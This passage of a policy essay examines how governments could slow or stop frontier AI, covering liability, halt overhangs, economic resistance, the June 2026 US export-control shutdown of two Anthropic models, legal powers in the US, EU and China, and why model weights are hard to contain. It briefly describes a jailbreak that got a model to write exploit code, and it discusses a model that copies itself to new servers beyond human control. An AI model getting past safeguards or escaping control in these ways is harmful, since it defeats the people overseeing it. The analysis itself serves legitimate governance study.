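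Sacks would rely on product liability and market pressure. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wished, but to stop asking for an approval process or an antitrust waiver, which he said would let them form a "cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). The European Union has chosen a similar form of liability. From 9 December 2026, it treats standalone software as a product, and the maker can be liable even if it was not careless.

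Relying on liability instead of licensing would avoid creating an agency that companies could capture. But courts award damages after the harm, and a company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company from risking a disaster large enough to bankrupt it. Each company would also have to slow down alone and lose ground to any rival that did not, unless a law required them all to slow down or an antitrust waiver let them agree to do so.

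### How officials could abuse the power

Even people who trust regulators today may not want to give the same powers to their successors. Nobody can define a dangerous model precisely in advance, so a law that lets officials stop one has to leave them some discretion. Officials could use that discretion against a company that had criticised the government, or ask a company to change its chatbot's answers about politics before approving a release. A leading company can lose half its lead in six weeks, so the threat of a delay may be enough to make it comply without an order, and the public might never learn of the threat.

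The events of 2026 make this fear reasonable. The administration had been feuding openly with Anthropic for months before its export controls led the company to suspend two models in June. The feud does not prove a political motive, and officials also restricted an OpenAI model. But outsiders could not easily tell whether the restrictions were meant for security or as punishment. Combs (2026) reports in *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* that they quickly drew criticism.

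Quintin Pope raised a broader version of the worry in the 2023 debate. He thought the greatest danger from AI was that it would concentrate power, because AI systems could serve a dictator or a corporation more loyally than people do. He expected regulation that leaves frontier AI to a few supposedly safe companies to make this worse, though he would support rules that helped small labs catch up.

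These objections apply to some measures more than others. Officials have many more chances to pick favourites when they approve models one at a time than when they apply the same limit on research compute to every large company. A badly drafted law would add to the danger of abuse, but a well-drafted one could reduce it, for example by requiring officials to publish their reasons, letting courts review orders quickly, and making each order expire unless someone outside the agency renewed it. The US government has already restricted models without a law written for the purpose, so if no such law is passed, officials would keep the powers they used in June, with few of these safeguards.

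### What piles up during a halt

According to the overhang argument, a halt on training could leave everyone less safe once it ends. A new model's capabilities depend largely on how much compute goes into training it and how efficiently its makers use that compute. Chip production and research into better methods continue during a halt. When it ends, companies can use all the accumulated chips and methods, and their models may improve in one jump instead of a series of smaller steps. Researchers would then have no chance to find and fix problems in the intermediate models.

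Suppose the compute in the largest training run grows 4-fold a year, close to the recent rate for notable models, and better methods make each unit of compute 3 times as useful each year, the low end of the estimates in *The Closing Window*. Effective compute, the product of the two, grows 12-fold a year. Without a halt, it would be 12² = 144 times today's level after two years. The table shows the result of a two-year halt under different limits. "Lasting delay" is how far companies remain behind where they would have been without the halt, assuming growth returns to 12-fold a year afterwards.

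| What governments limit for two years | Effective compute available when the halt ends (today = 1) | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 4² × 3² = 144 | None |
| Training runs, with research at half speed | 4² × 3 = 48 | About 5 months |
| Training runs and the number and quality of chips | 3² = 9 | About 13 months |
| Training runs and chips, with research at half speed | 3 | About 19 months |
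| Training runs, chips and all research | 1 | 24 months |

If *E* is the effective compute available at the end, the lasting delay in years is log(144/*E*) ÷ log 12. In the first row, companies go straight from 1 to 144 as soon as they can finish a training run. People have had two more years to study today's models, but companies have skipped every model in between. Limiting chips makes the jump 16 times smaller. Limiting research also helps, but it is much harder to enforce because a researcher can work on a better method with few chips or none. If methods improved 60-fold a year, the high end of the estimates, freezing the supply of chips for two years would delay progress by only about six months.

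The first row is probably too pessimistic, because a halt would slow research somewhat even if research were not banned. Researchers need large training runs to find out whether a method works at scale, and they would not have newer models to help them. Companies might also order fewer chips if they could not train with them, unless they expected the halt to end soon.

A government could also lift the halt in steps. If each new model could use at most 3.5 times the effective compute of the one before, and companies had to spend six months on each, they would need four models and two years to reach 144 times the starting level. The halt would then have a lasting effect, and researchers could test each model. But inspectors would have to count chips and also measure progress in methods, and companies keep their best methods secret.

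In 2023, Nora Belrose doubted that politicians would lift a pause carefully. She argued that as countries outside the pause caught up, pressure would grow to end it all at once. She also expected secret labs to rent computers abroad and the least cautious researchers to move to countries without a pause, while safety researchers might need official permission for their experiments. Matthew Barnett instead worried that a pause might drag on, noting that some supposedly temporary bans had become permanent. He thought it might eventually collapse in a sudden jump or require harsh international pressure to maintain.

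The overhang argument depends on progress being gradual without a halt, which was easier to believe in 2023. AI systems now help build their successors, so companies may soon improve their models in large jumps even if nobody pauses. A waiting period before new models can do research is meant to prevent those jumps. Because training continues during the wait, it creates a much smaller overhang than a halt does.

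### Why governments might not act

A government that rejected all four arguments might still hesitate over the economic cost. In May, Sacks wrote that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". He put AI's share of economic growth in the first quarter of 2026 at 75%. Bove (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*, explains where such a figure comes from. Spending on information-processing equipment, software, and research and development accounted for 1.52 percentage points of the economy's 2% growth.

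This figure overstates how much AI itself contributes. The categories include ordinary software and research unrelated to AI, and many of the computers are imports, which statisticians subtract when they calculate GDP. But the figure does point to a real weakness. Because it measures growth in investment, the contribution would vanish if companies merely spent the same amount as before. If all 1.52 points disappeared and nothing else changed, the economy would slow seriously but still grow by about 0.5%.

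Future investment may matter even more. In *AI Spending Surge Could Add 3% To US GDP*, Suresh (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley forecast in the spring that the five largest cloud companies would spend a combined $805 billion on capital projects. The American Edge Project, a pro-technology advocacy group, counted nearly 2,800 US data centres announced or under construction. It expected them to create about 4.7 million temporary jobs but only 700,000 permanent ones. A halt in construction would therefore affect builders long before most AI users noticed.

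The armed forces have come to rely on the same companies. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Officials who use AI for military work and fear that China would keep developing it have their own reasons to oppose a halt.

Companies also spend heavily on politics, but not all on the same side. Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict AI regulation, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. VandeHei and Allen report that by 30 November Brockman and Sam Altman were calling, in a joint memo, for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people.

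Public support for limits has not yet produced a law. Parekh writes that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. But Londoño (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that a bill must still get past a president whose administration prefers light regulation. Congress would need two-thirds majorities in both houses to override a veto by President Trump. Londoño, who works at the libertarian Cato Institute, sees the new Congress as a chance to pass modest rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

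### What the money would and would not block

These interests are a much stronger reason to oppose some measures than others. The waiting period Amodei proposes would leave every product on sale and every chip in use, so its cost to the wider economy would be small, though Sacks objects to making such limits compulsory.

A short pause in training would cost more, though much less than a shutdown. Customers could keep paying for existing models, and companies could use their training chips to run those models. If every major company paused at once, none would lose customers to a rival's newer model, and profits might rise for a while because training is so expensive. Anthropic kept selling its models during its six-week delay. VandeHei and Allen report that some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic want their companies to stop training new models entirely.

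The main losers from a short pause would be those counting on rapid growth, such as chipmakers, data centre builders and investors. Their losses would depend on how long they expected the pause to last. A company that expected training to resume in six months would probably keep building, which would protect the economy but add to the overhang. If it expected a ten-year halt, it would have little reason to build data centres for training, and its investors would lose most of the future revenue that justifies its share price. A government that also limited chips to prevent an overhang would bring those losses forward, so a more effective halt would be likely to face more opposition.

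A shutdown of existing models would hurt far more people, including the government itself and businesses that have built AI into their work. Yet the US government imposed its June export controls on Anthropic even though Sacks had long argued against such controls and much investment depended on AI. This suggests economic interests cannot block every strong measure, at least when officials see a threat to national security and expect the disruption to be brief. But the suspension lasted only weeks and affected one company, and no government has yet asked the whole industry to accept a long disruption.

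## What the law allows, and the US shutdown of two models in June 2026

In June 2026, US officials forced two frontier models offline using export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries. At the time, no law gave any agency the job of approving or banning AI models. The episode is the best evidence so far of what a government can do to AI companies with its existing powers.

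### Eighteen days in June

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump had chosen a voluntary approach. His executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directed the National Security Agency (NSA) to use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Companies could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump called off signing that draft because he did not want to endanger the American lead in AI, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. The signed order rules out reading the framework as authority for compulsory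 licensing.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking attempts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations, for finding and fixing weaknesses in software. Because the two versions shared a model, anyone who fully bypassed Fable 5's safeguards would have had something close to Mythos 5.

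At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) notes that the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the shutdown and said its other models would stay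 available.

The shutdown also affected the US government itself. According to an official's account reported by Defense One (2026), the NSA's red teams, which attack systems to find their weaknesses, could no longer use Mythos because their access came through Anthropic's programme for trusted partners.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Fable 5, the public version with more safeguards, stayed offline. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models after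 18 days, citing a new evaluation of the risk that they would reach the wrong hands (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

### The disputed jailbreak

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was and how Anthropic responded.

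David Sacks, giving the government's side, described a jailbreak that made a cyberweapon usable. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A White House official told Politico that officials spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate before they turned to export controls. A congresswoman later asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), about reports that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026).

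According to Anthropic, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The model found several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then gave the exploit task to eight other models and that all eight could do it. They included Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which no American export order could have withdrawn.

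The public evidence favours Anthropic on how dangerous this jailbreak was. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and the government has not published its evaluation. Officials may also have worried more about what a better jailbreak would unlock than about the one demonstrated. Anthropic says nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, but it expects someone eventually will.

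To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also refuses harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official research. Ten days before the shutdown, Trump had left this kind of cooperation up to the companies, but the shutdown order gave officials a way to get it from a company that had refused them.

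### How export law reached a chatbot

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of civilian goods, software and technology that could have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS normally gives public notice of a new rule and invites comments. It can avoid that delay by sending a company an "is-informed" letter, which tells the company that it needs a licence immediately.

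BIS had regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The letter to Anthropic was far broader because it covered every foreigner in the world.

It could cover foreigners in the United States because an export does not have to cross a border. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If an Indian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco reads controlled source code, for example, the employer has exported the code to India. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

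Lutnick cited two provisions. Under 15 C.F.R. 744.22, BIS can require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Under 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), the department can set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

Neither provision fits the letter well. The military intelligence rule concerns a short list of countries, but Lutnick's ban applied equally to a Canadian programmer and a Chinese intelligence officer. The emerging-technology provision falls under section 4817, another part of which requires an interagency process and public notice. Four House members, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed those steps (the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Kessler told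 Congress in July that BIS does not need other departments' approval to send an is-informed letter. That defends the use of the letter but does not settle whether the department could treat the models as a newly controlled technology without public notice.

### Whether using a model is an export

Even if BIS could control the models themselves, it may have had no power over people who only used them. When someone sends Fable 5 a question, Anthropic's servers run the model and send back text. The user never receives the weights or source code, so it is unclear what the company has exported.

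BIS's past positions support this objection. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which remain on its website, BIS said that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The law firm reads the bill, still pending in June, as a sign that BIS lacked that power.

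The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds two arguments from the regulations. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that the mere potential to see a technology is not a release. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can, with much effort, work out some of the source code from it.

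That second argument matters because the government's best reply is that a foreign company with access alone could eventually gain much of Fable 5's ability through distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of distilling its models. But the deemed-export rule lets a company give foreign staff object code even though they might reverse-engineer it. The Harvard Law Review essay finds little reason to treat a chatbot's answers more strictly because they might be used for distillation.

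Rozenshtein suggests another defence. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some of a model's answers, such as detailed instructions for using hacking tools, could meet that definition. This would justify controls on dangerous answers. But to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block them, which the two sides dispute.

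The objection is strong but might not succeed in court. An agency can change its interpretation of its own rules if it gives reasons, and Congress sometimes passes a law to clarify a power the government already has. The government has a much stronger legal case for restricting access to model weights. An employee who handles them has the technology itself, so Lutnick could probably have barred Anthropic's foreign engineers from working with them, even if he had no power to stop a customer in Toronto from asking Fable 5 a question.

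No court has decided the matter. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company that employs developers in Canada, sued the government in Washington. It said losing Fable 5 had done it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion argued that Lutnick had exceeded his powers under the Export Control Reform Act, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports, and that a model and its answers are informational materials, which another statute protects from some controls. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from its lawyers, Spencer Fane.

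Officials could therefore use the same legal theory again, and a short order might end before any judge could rule on it. The Export Control Reform Act also makes a challenge harder, because it exempts decisions under the Act from the usual law on court review of agencies. A challenger has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Defying an order while waiting for a ruling is a serious risk, because a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it within hours.

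### What the order did not reach

The speed of the shutdown is good evidence that a government can cut off a model that runs only on its maker's servers. But Lutnick's letter covered two finished models, and Anthropic could still train new ones. The company's American employees could also legally have used Fable 5 to help build its successor. By December, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2, the top model on Raschka's index.

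American customers lost access, though the letter did not bar them, because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this and used export law to ban the model for everyone, which amounts to a licensing system. If that was the plan, it may not work as well a second time, because a company that checked passports or residence permits could obey the same letter and keep serving customers in the United States.

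Export law might slow training by restricting who can work on it. BIS could require licences before foreign engineers worked with the weights or training methods of any new model, which would delay a laboratory that depended on those engineers. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problems the government is worried about, and make it harder for American companies to recruit abroad. An American company could still use citizens and permanent residents, and the provisions Lutnick cited offer no obvious way to stop it from training a model with them in the United States.

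The episode is also weak evidence about how long an order could last. Lutnick's letter would have stayed in force until BIS replaced or withdrew it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026). But both sides wanted a quick settlement, because Anthropic was losing business and the government had reason to fear that a long ban would reduce confidence in American AI companies. If the ban had lasted a year, Anthropic would have had much more reason to sue, and a court would have had time to rule.

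The Atlantic Council proposes that emergency orders against widely used models expire after 30 days unless the government renews them with new evidence. That limit would not have shortened the June order. The Council also proposes requiring officials to send Congress written evidence of broad, ongoing harm within 48 hours. This would have mattered more, because Anthropic spent the first days of the shutdown responding to evidence it had received only verbally.

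### Requests instead of orders

While Fable 5 was offline, officials also got OpenAI to restrict a model, this time without sending a letter. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners before any wider release. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The Information reported that Sam Altman told his staff this was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible. On 26 June OpenAI gave access to about 20 customers. It agreed to the process as a short-term step but said it should not become "the long-term default".

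The government needs no legal basis for a request like this if the company agrees, and there is no order for a court to overturn. But the company still has reason to fear the consequences of refusing. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Being limited to 20 customers for a few weeks was a much smaller loss for OpenAI than an order like the one Anthropic received might have been.

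By July the two companies also needed the government's approval for their lists of organisations that received early access to their models for cybersecurity work. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House called this voluntary and that people familiar with the arrangement disagreed. Lori Trahan, the Democrat behind the FRONTIER Act, objected that political appointees were choosing who could use new models: "No law. No process. No oversight."

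Courts can limit this kind of pressure when it turns into punishment. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. On 27 August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for criticising the government (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). The ruling, which the government was expected to fight, makes it riskier for officials to retaliate openly, but it gives a company much less protection against a polite request that officials can justify with evidence of a security risk.

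The most recent reported request concerned research on cryptography, the mathematics behind encryption. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this work and leave any further research to a small team coordinating with the agency. The NSA made the request weeks earlier because it feared that AI was getting close to breaking the encryption that protects the internet, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compared the agency's efforts to "a secret regulatory regime".

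In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. Three days later the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). If the original account is right, officials have tried to influence what AI companies study as well as what they release. Even then, the request covered one narrow subject, and the companies could have agreed to all of it without slowing the training of a general-purpose model.

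### Other powers in the United States

Other existing powers could also stop a company from offering a model, but few would clearly let a government stop its training.

| Existing power | Could it stop a release or service? | Could it stop training? |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Yes, at least for foreigners, if courts accept that use is an export | Only by keeping foreign staff away from the work |
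| US emergency economic powers | Perhaps, for foreigners | Probably not, if the work is domestic |
| US Defense Production Act | Perhaps, by putting government work first | Perhaps, by claiming a company's compute |
| EU AI Act | Yes, within the EU | No |
| China's generative AI rules | Yes, for services to the Chinese public | No |
| Chinese officials' informal control of companies | Yes | Probably |

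The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia, so it covers online services more clearly than the export rules do. But according to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, it is an even weaker basis for the June order, partly because Congress has barred its use against informational materials, which may include a model's answers. It would be weaker still against training, because there may be no foreign transaction to block when an American company trains a model on its own chips.

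The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closer to letting a president stop or slow AI development. A president can use it to make companies fill government orders before others, and to allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. An administration might claim much of a company's compute for defence work, which would leave less for training. Ordering the company to leave its chips idle would be harder to justify, since Congress wrote the Act to help the country produce what it needs. Most of the Act also expires unless Congress renews it.

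President Biden used the Act more modestly in a 2023 executive order, which required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A reporting rule does not slow development, but officials would need the same information to enforce any limit on training.

During a war or the threat of one, the president can also close communications facilities under the Communications Act of 1934. It is uncertain whether this power covers data centres. If it does, the president could cut a data centre's connections, which would immediately stop customers from using a model there, but the chips inside could continue a training run without the internet.

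### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act expressly provides for taking a general-purpose model off the market. The European Commission can evaluate a model and ask the company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company that ignores one up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

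The power does not extend to training, because the Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. A company must still notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. An American company that objected to a recall could leave the European market and keep training at home. The Commission's influence over frontier development therefore depends on how much revenue companies would give up to avoid its conditions.

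Regulators can also use older European laws to force a service out of a single country. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. As with Fable 5, the company made changes and the service came back.

China has required approval for public chatbots since 2023. Before a company offers a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, it must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials test how the model answers, especially on political subjects, so the process works much like licensing. The rules exempt companies that develop models without offering them to the Chinese public, so a company can train a model without approval.

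But Chinese officials have never depended on published rules to control large companies. In November 2020, two days before trading was due to begin, regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the largest in history. In July 2021 they had the ride-hailing company Didi removed from app stores within days of its listing in New York. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the Cyberspace Administration had told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's AI chips, a direct intervention in the supply of compute.

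No order to stop a Chinese training run is publicly known, so the evidence comes from how Chinese officials have treated other businesses. It suggests that Beijing could stop Moonshot or DeepSeek from training a model by privately telling it to stop, and that neither company would dare to challenge the order in court. Washington would probably need a new law, or a very broad reading of an existing one, to force Anthropic or OpenAI to stop.

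## Why AI models are harder to contain than nuclear reactors

Even a government with full legal authority has to find AI development before it can stop it. People who think governments can control AI often point to nuclear technology, which states have restricted for decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this comparison in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They note that private companies may not enrich uranium without government oversight, and that operators can shut a reactor down quickly in an emergency. They want companies to build AI chips and data centres that regulators could switch off just as fast.

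A data centre resembles a reactor in that it is a large, expensive building connected to the power grid, but a finished model has almost none of the properties that make a reactor easy to control.

| | Nuclear power reactor | Finished AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of another one | Billions of dollars | The price of a portable drive |
| Size | A fixed site, with tens of tonnes of uranium in the core | About one terabyte for the top open models |
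| Visibility | The building and its waste heat show up on satellite images | A file like any other |
| Scarce inputs | Enriched uranium, very large steel parts, specialist engineers | None to copy it, a few AI chips to run it |
| Time to make | Usually five years or more | Months to train, hours to copy |
| Confirming a shutdown | Inspectors can check that it is cold and count the fuel | Possible on servers that inspectors watch, but not for copies elsewhere |
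| Getting rid of it | Workers remove the fuel and dismantle the plant | Nobody can prove that no copy survives |

The most important difference is that an AI model is far cheaper to copy than a reactor. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which entered service in 2023 and 2024, cost about $35 billion together, and each had to be built. Someone with a one-gigabit internet connection can copy a one-terabyte model in a little over two hours, and the copy works exactly as well as the original.

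States have occasionally hidden reactors. Syria built one in the desert at Al Kibar, inside a building designed to look ordinary, and foreign intelligence services did not confirm it was a reactor until 2007. Israel bombed it that September, and Syria never rebuilt it. Bombing a data centre would destroy the chips inside, but not any copies of a model's weights stored elsewhere.

A model is easier to shut down safely than a reactor. A reactor's control rods end the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat and needs cooling long afterwards. Cutting the power to a server is physically harmless, but it is hard to know that nobody is running the same model on another server.

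### Why running a model takes so few chips

Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* bases much of its argument on the gap between the 10,000 to 100,000 chips that train a frontier model and the few that can run it. The gap comes from the difference in how much text is processed. Models read and write in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token and running the model takes about two, but training goes through trillions of tokens, while a user may want only a few thousand.

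Someone who copies a model's weights pays for none of its training and needs only enough chips to hold the weights in memory. One server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, can hold a terabyte. Producing text also takes little computation compared with training. A model that uses 50 billion of its weights for each token needs about 10¹¹ FLOP to produce one token. If the company spent 10²⁶ FLOP on training, the same amount of computation could produce 10¹⁵ tokens, enough for more than seven billion novels.

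Before a dangerous model is trained, a government has to watch a limited number of very large data centers, but once the model exists, the government has to worry about any server in the world that could run it. Barnett thinks that controlling so many small machines may be prohibitively difficult, and that never training the model would be far easier.

A thief with a single server could run only a few copies of a large model at a useful speed, so an attack by thousands of agents would still need a large data centre. Companies also get better results by letting a model work on a problem for longer (inference scaling), which takes more computation. Barnett concedes that a model that needed huge amounts of this extra computation to become dangerous might be dangerous only on large clusters that inspectors were already watching. These limits would not prevent a harm that takes only one good answer,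 such as workable instructions for making a pathogen.

### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

Nuclear inspectors can check whether a country has given up its weapons by accounting for its uranium, which cannot be copied. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear weapons around 1990. The International Atomic Energy Agency later compared the enrichment plant's records with the uranium the country still had, and found the totals consistent. If any had been missing, the inspectors would have known roughly how much to look for. Copying a model's weights leaves the original intact, so the same kind of accounting would not reveal a hidden copy.

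Training leaves behind copies of a model's weights, and the company sends more copies to every data centre that will serve customers. An inspector could watch engineers wipe every known copy and still not know whether someone had made another the week before.

Keeping tamper-proof logs from the first day of training would help, but Barnett doubts that they would be enough. Someone could still extract the weights through a side-channel attack, working out what a chip is computing from physical traces such as its power use. This would be difficult for outsiders but much easier for the developer, which owns the hardware and whose honesty the inspectors are trying to establish. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Once a company had trained a catastrophically dangerous model, he would have inspectors monitor what it ran on its chips, but he warns that someone might have copied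 the weights elsewhere before the monitoring began.

The difficulty of proving that a model has been deleted matters less when a government is dealing with a company on its own territory. The government can question employees under oath, protect whistleblowers and threaten prison, and it may reasonably accept the result. A rival state can do none of this, so if Washington told Beijing that Anthropic had deleted a model, Chinese officials would have to take the claim on trust.

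### Which failures governments could reverse

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett imagines that major governments have decided to restrain AI, and examines what could already have made that impossible. His plan would ban training above a compute threshold, move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that would undermine the threshold, and have states inspect one another. People could keep using existing models. He identifies 15 ways, in four groups, that states could lose the ability to carry out this plan, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

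| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | Methods of fooling the monitors |
| Training limits | Algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI and inference scaling | Training spread across many small sites; failure of limits on research | |
| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can survive without people | | |
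| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Company influence; states refusing inspection; weak enforcement |

All five failures in the first column involve knowledge or software. Governments can collect chips, at great expense, and politicians can change their minds, but nobody can take back a published model or make researchers forget a method. Barnett's most extreme case is a model that can obtain computing power and copy itself to new servers. He cites a RAND report that considered stopping such a system by setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere or shutting down the internet, and he thinks even those measures might fail.

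A reversible failure can still do permanent damage. According to Barnett, eight of the other 14 failures could lead directly to someone developing a catastrophically dangerous model. If two rival states refuse inspections for three years and then agree to them, they have reversed the failure, but any dangerous model that either trained in the meantime still exists.

The ratings are one researcher's judgments, and they depend on a broad definition. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build a model that could, or be modified to do either. He treats the models that existed when he wrote as safe to keep running. Someone who thinks today's coding models already give substantial help could argue from his definition that states have passed this point. He also designed the plan for governments that want high certainty. A government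 that would settle for delaying most dangerous work by a few years could tolerate some of these failures.

### How long a compute limit would last

Algorithmic progress is probably the most important of the irreversible failures, because it continues even if everyone follows the rules. Eventually, a group too small to attract attention could train a model that once required a giant data centre.

Take a group with 16 AI chips, which fit in two servers. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, and the group achieves 40% of that in practice. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so in a year the group can perform

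16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is about 500 times as large. If the compute needed for the same ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, the gap closes in log 500 ÷ log *g* years. That is 5.7 years if *g* is 3, 2.7 years if *g* is 10, and 1.5 years if *g* is 60. The group would then need another year to train the model.

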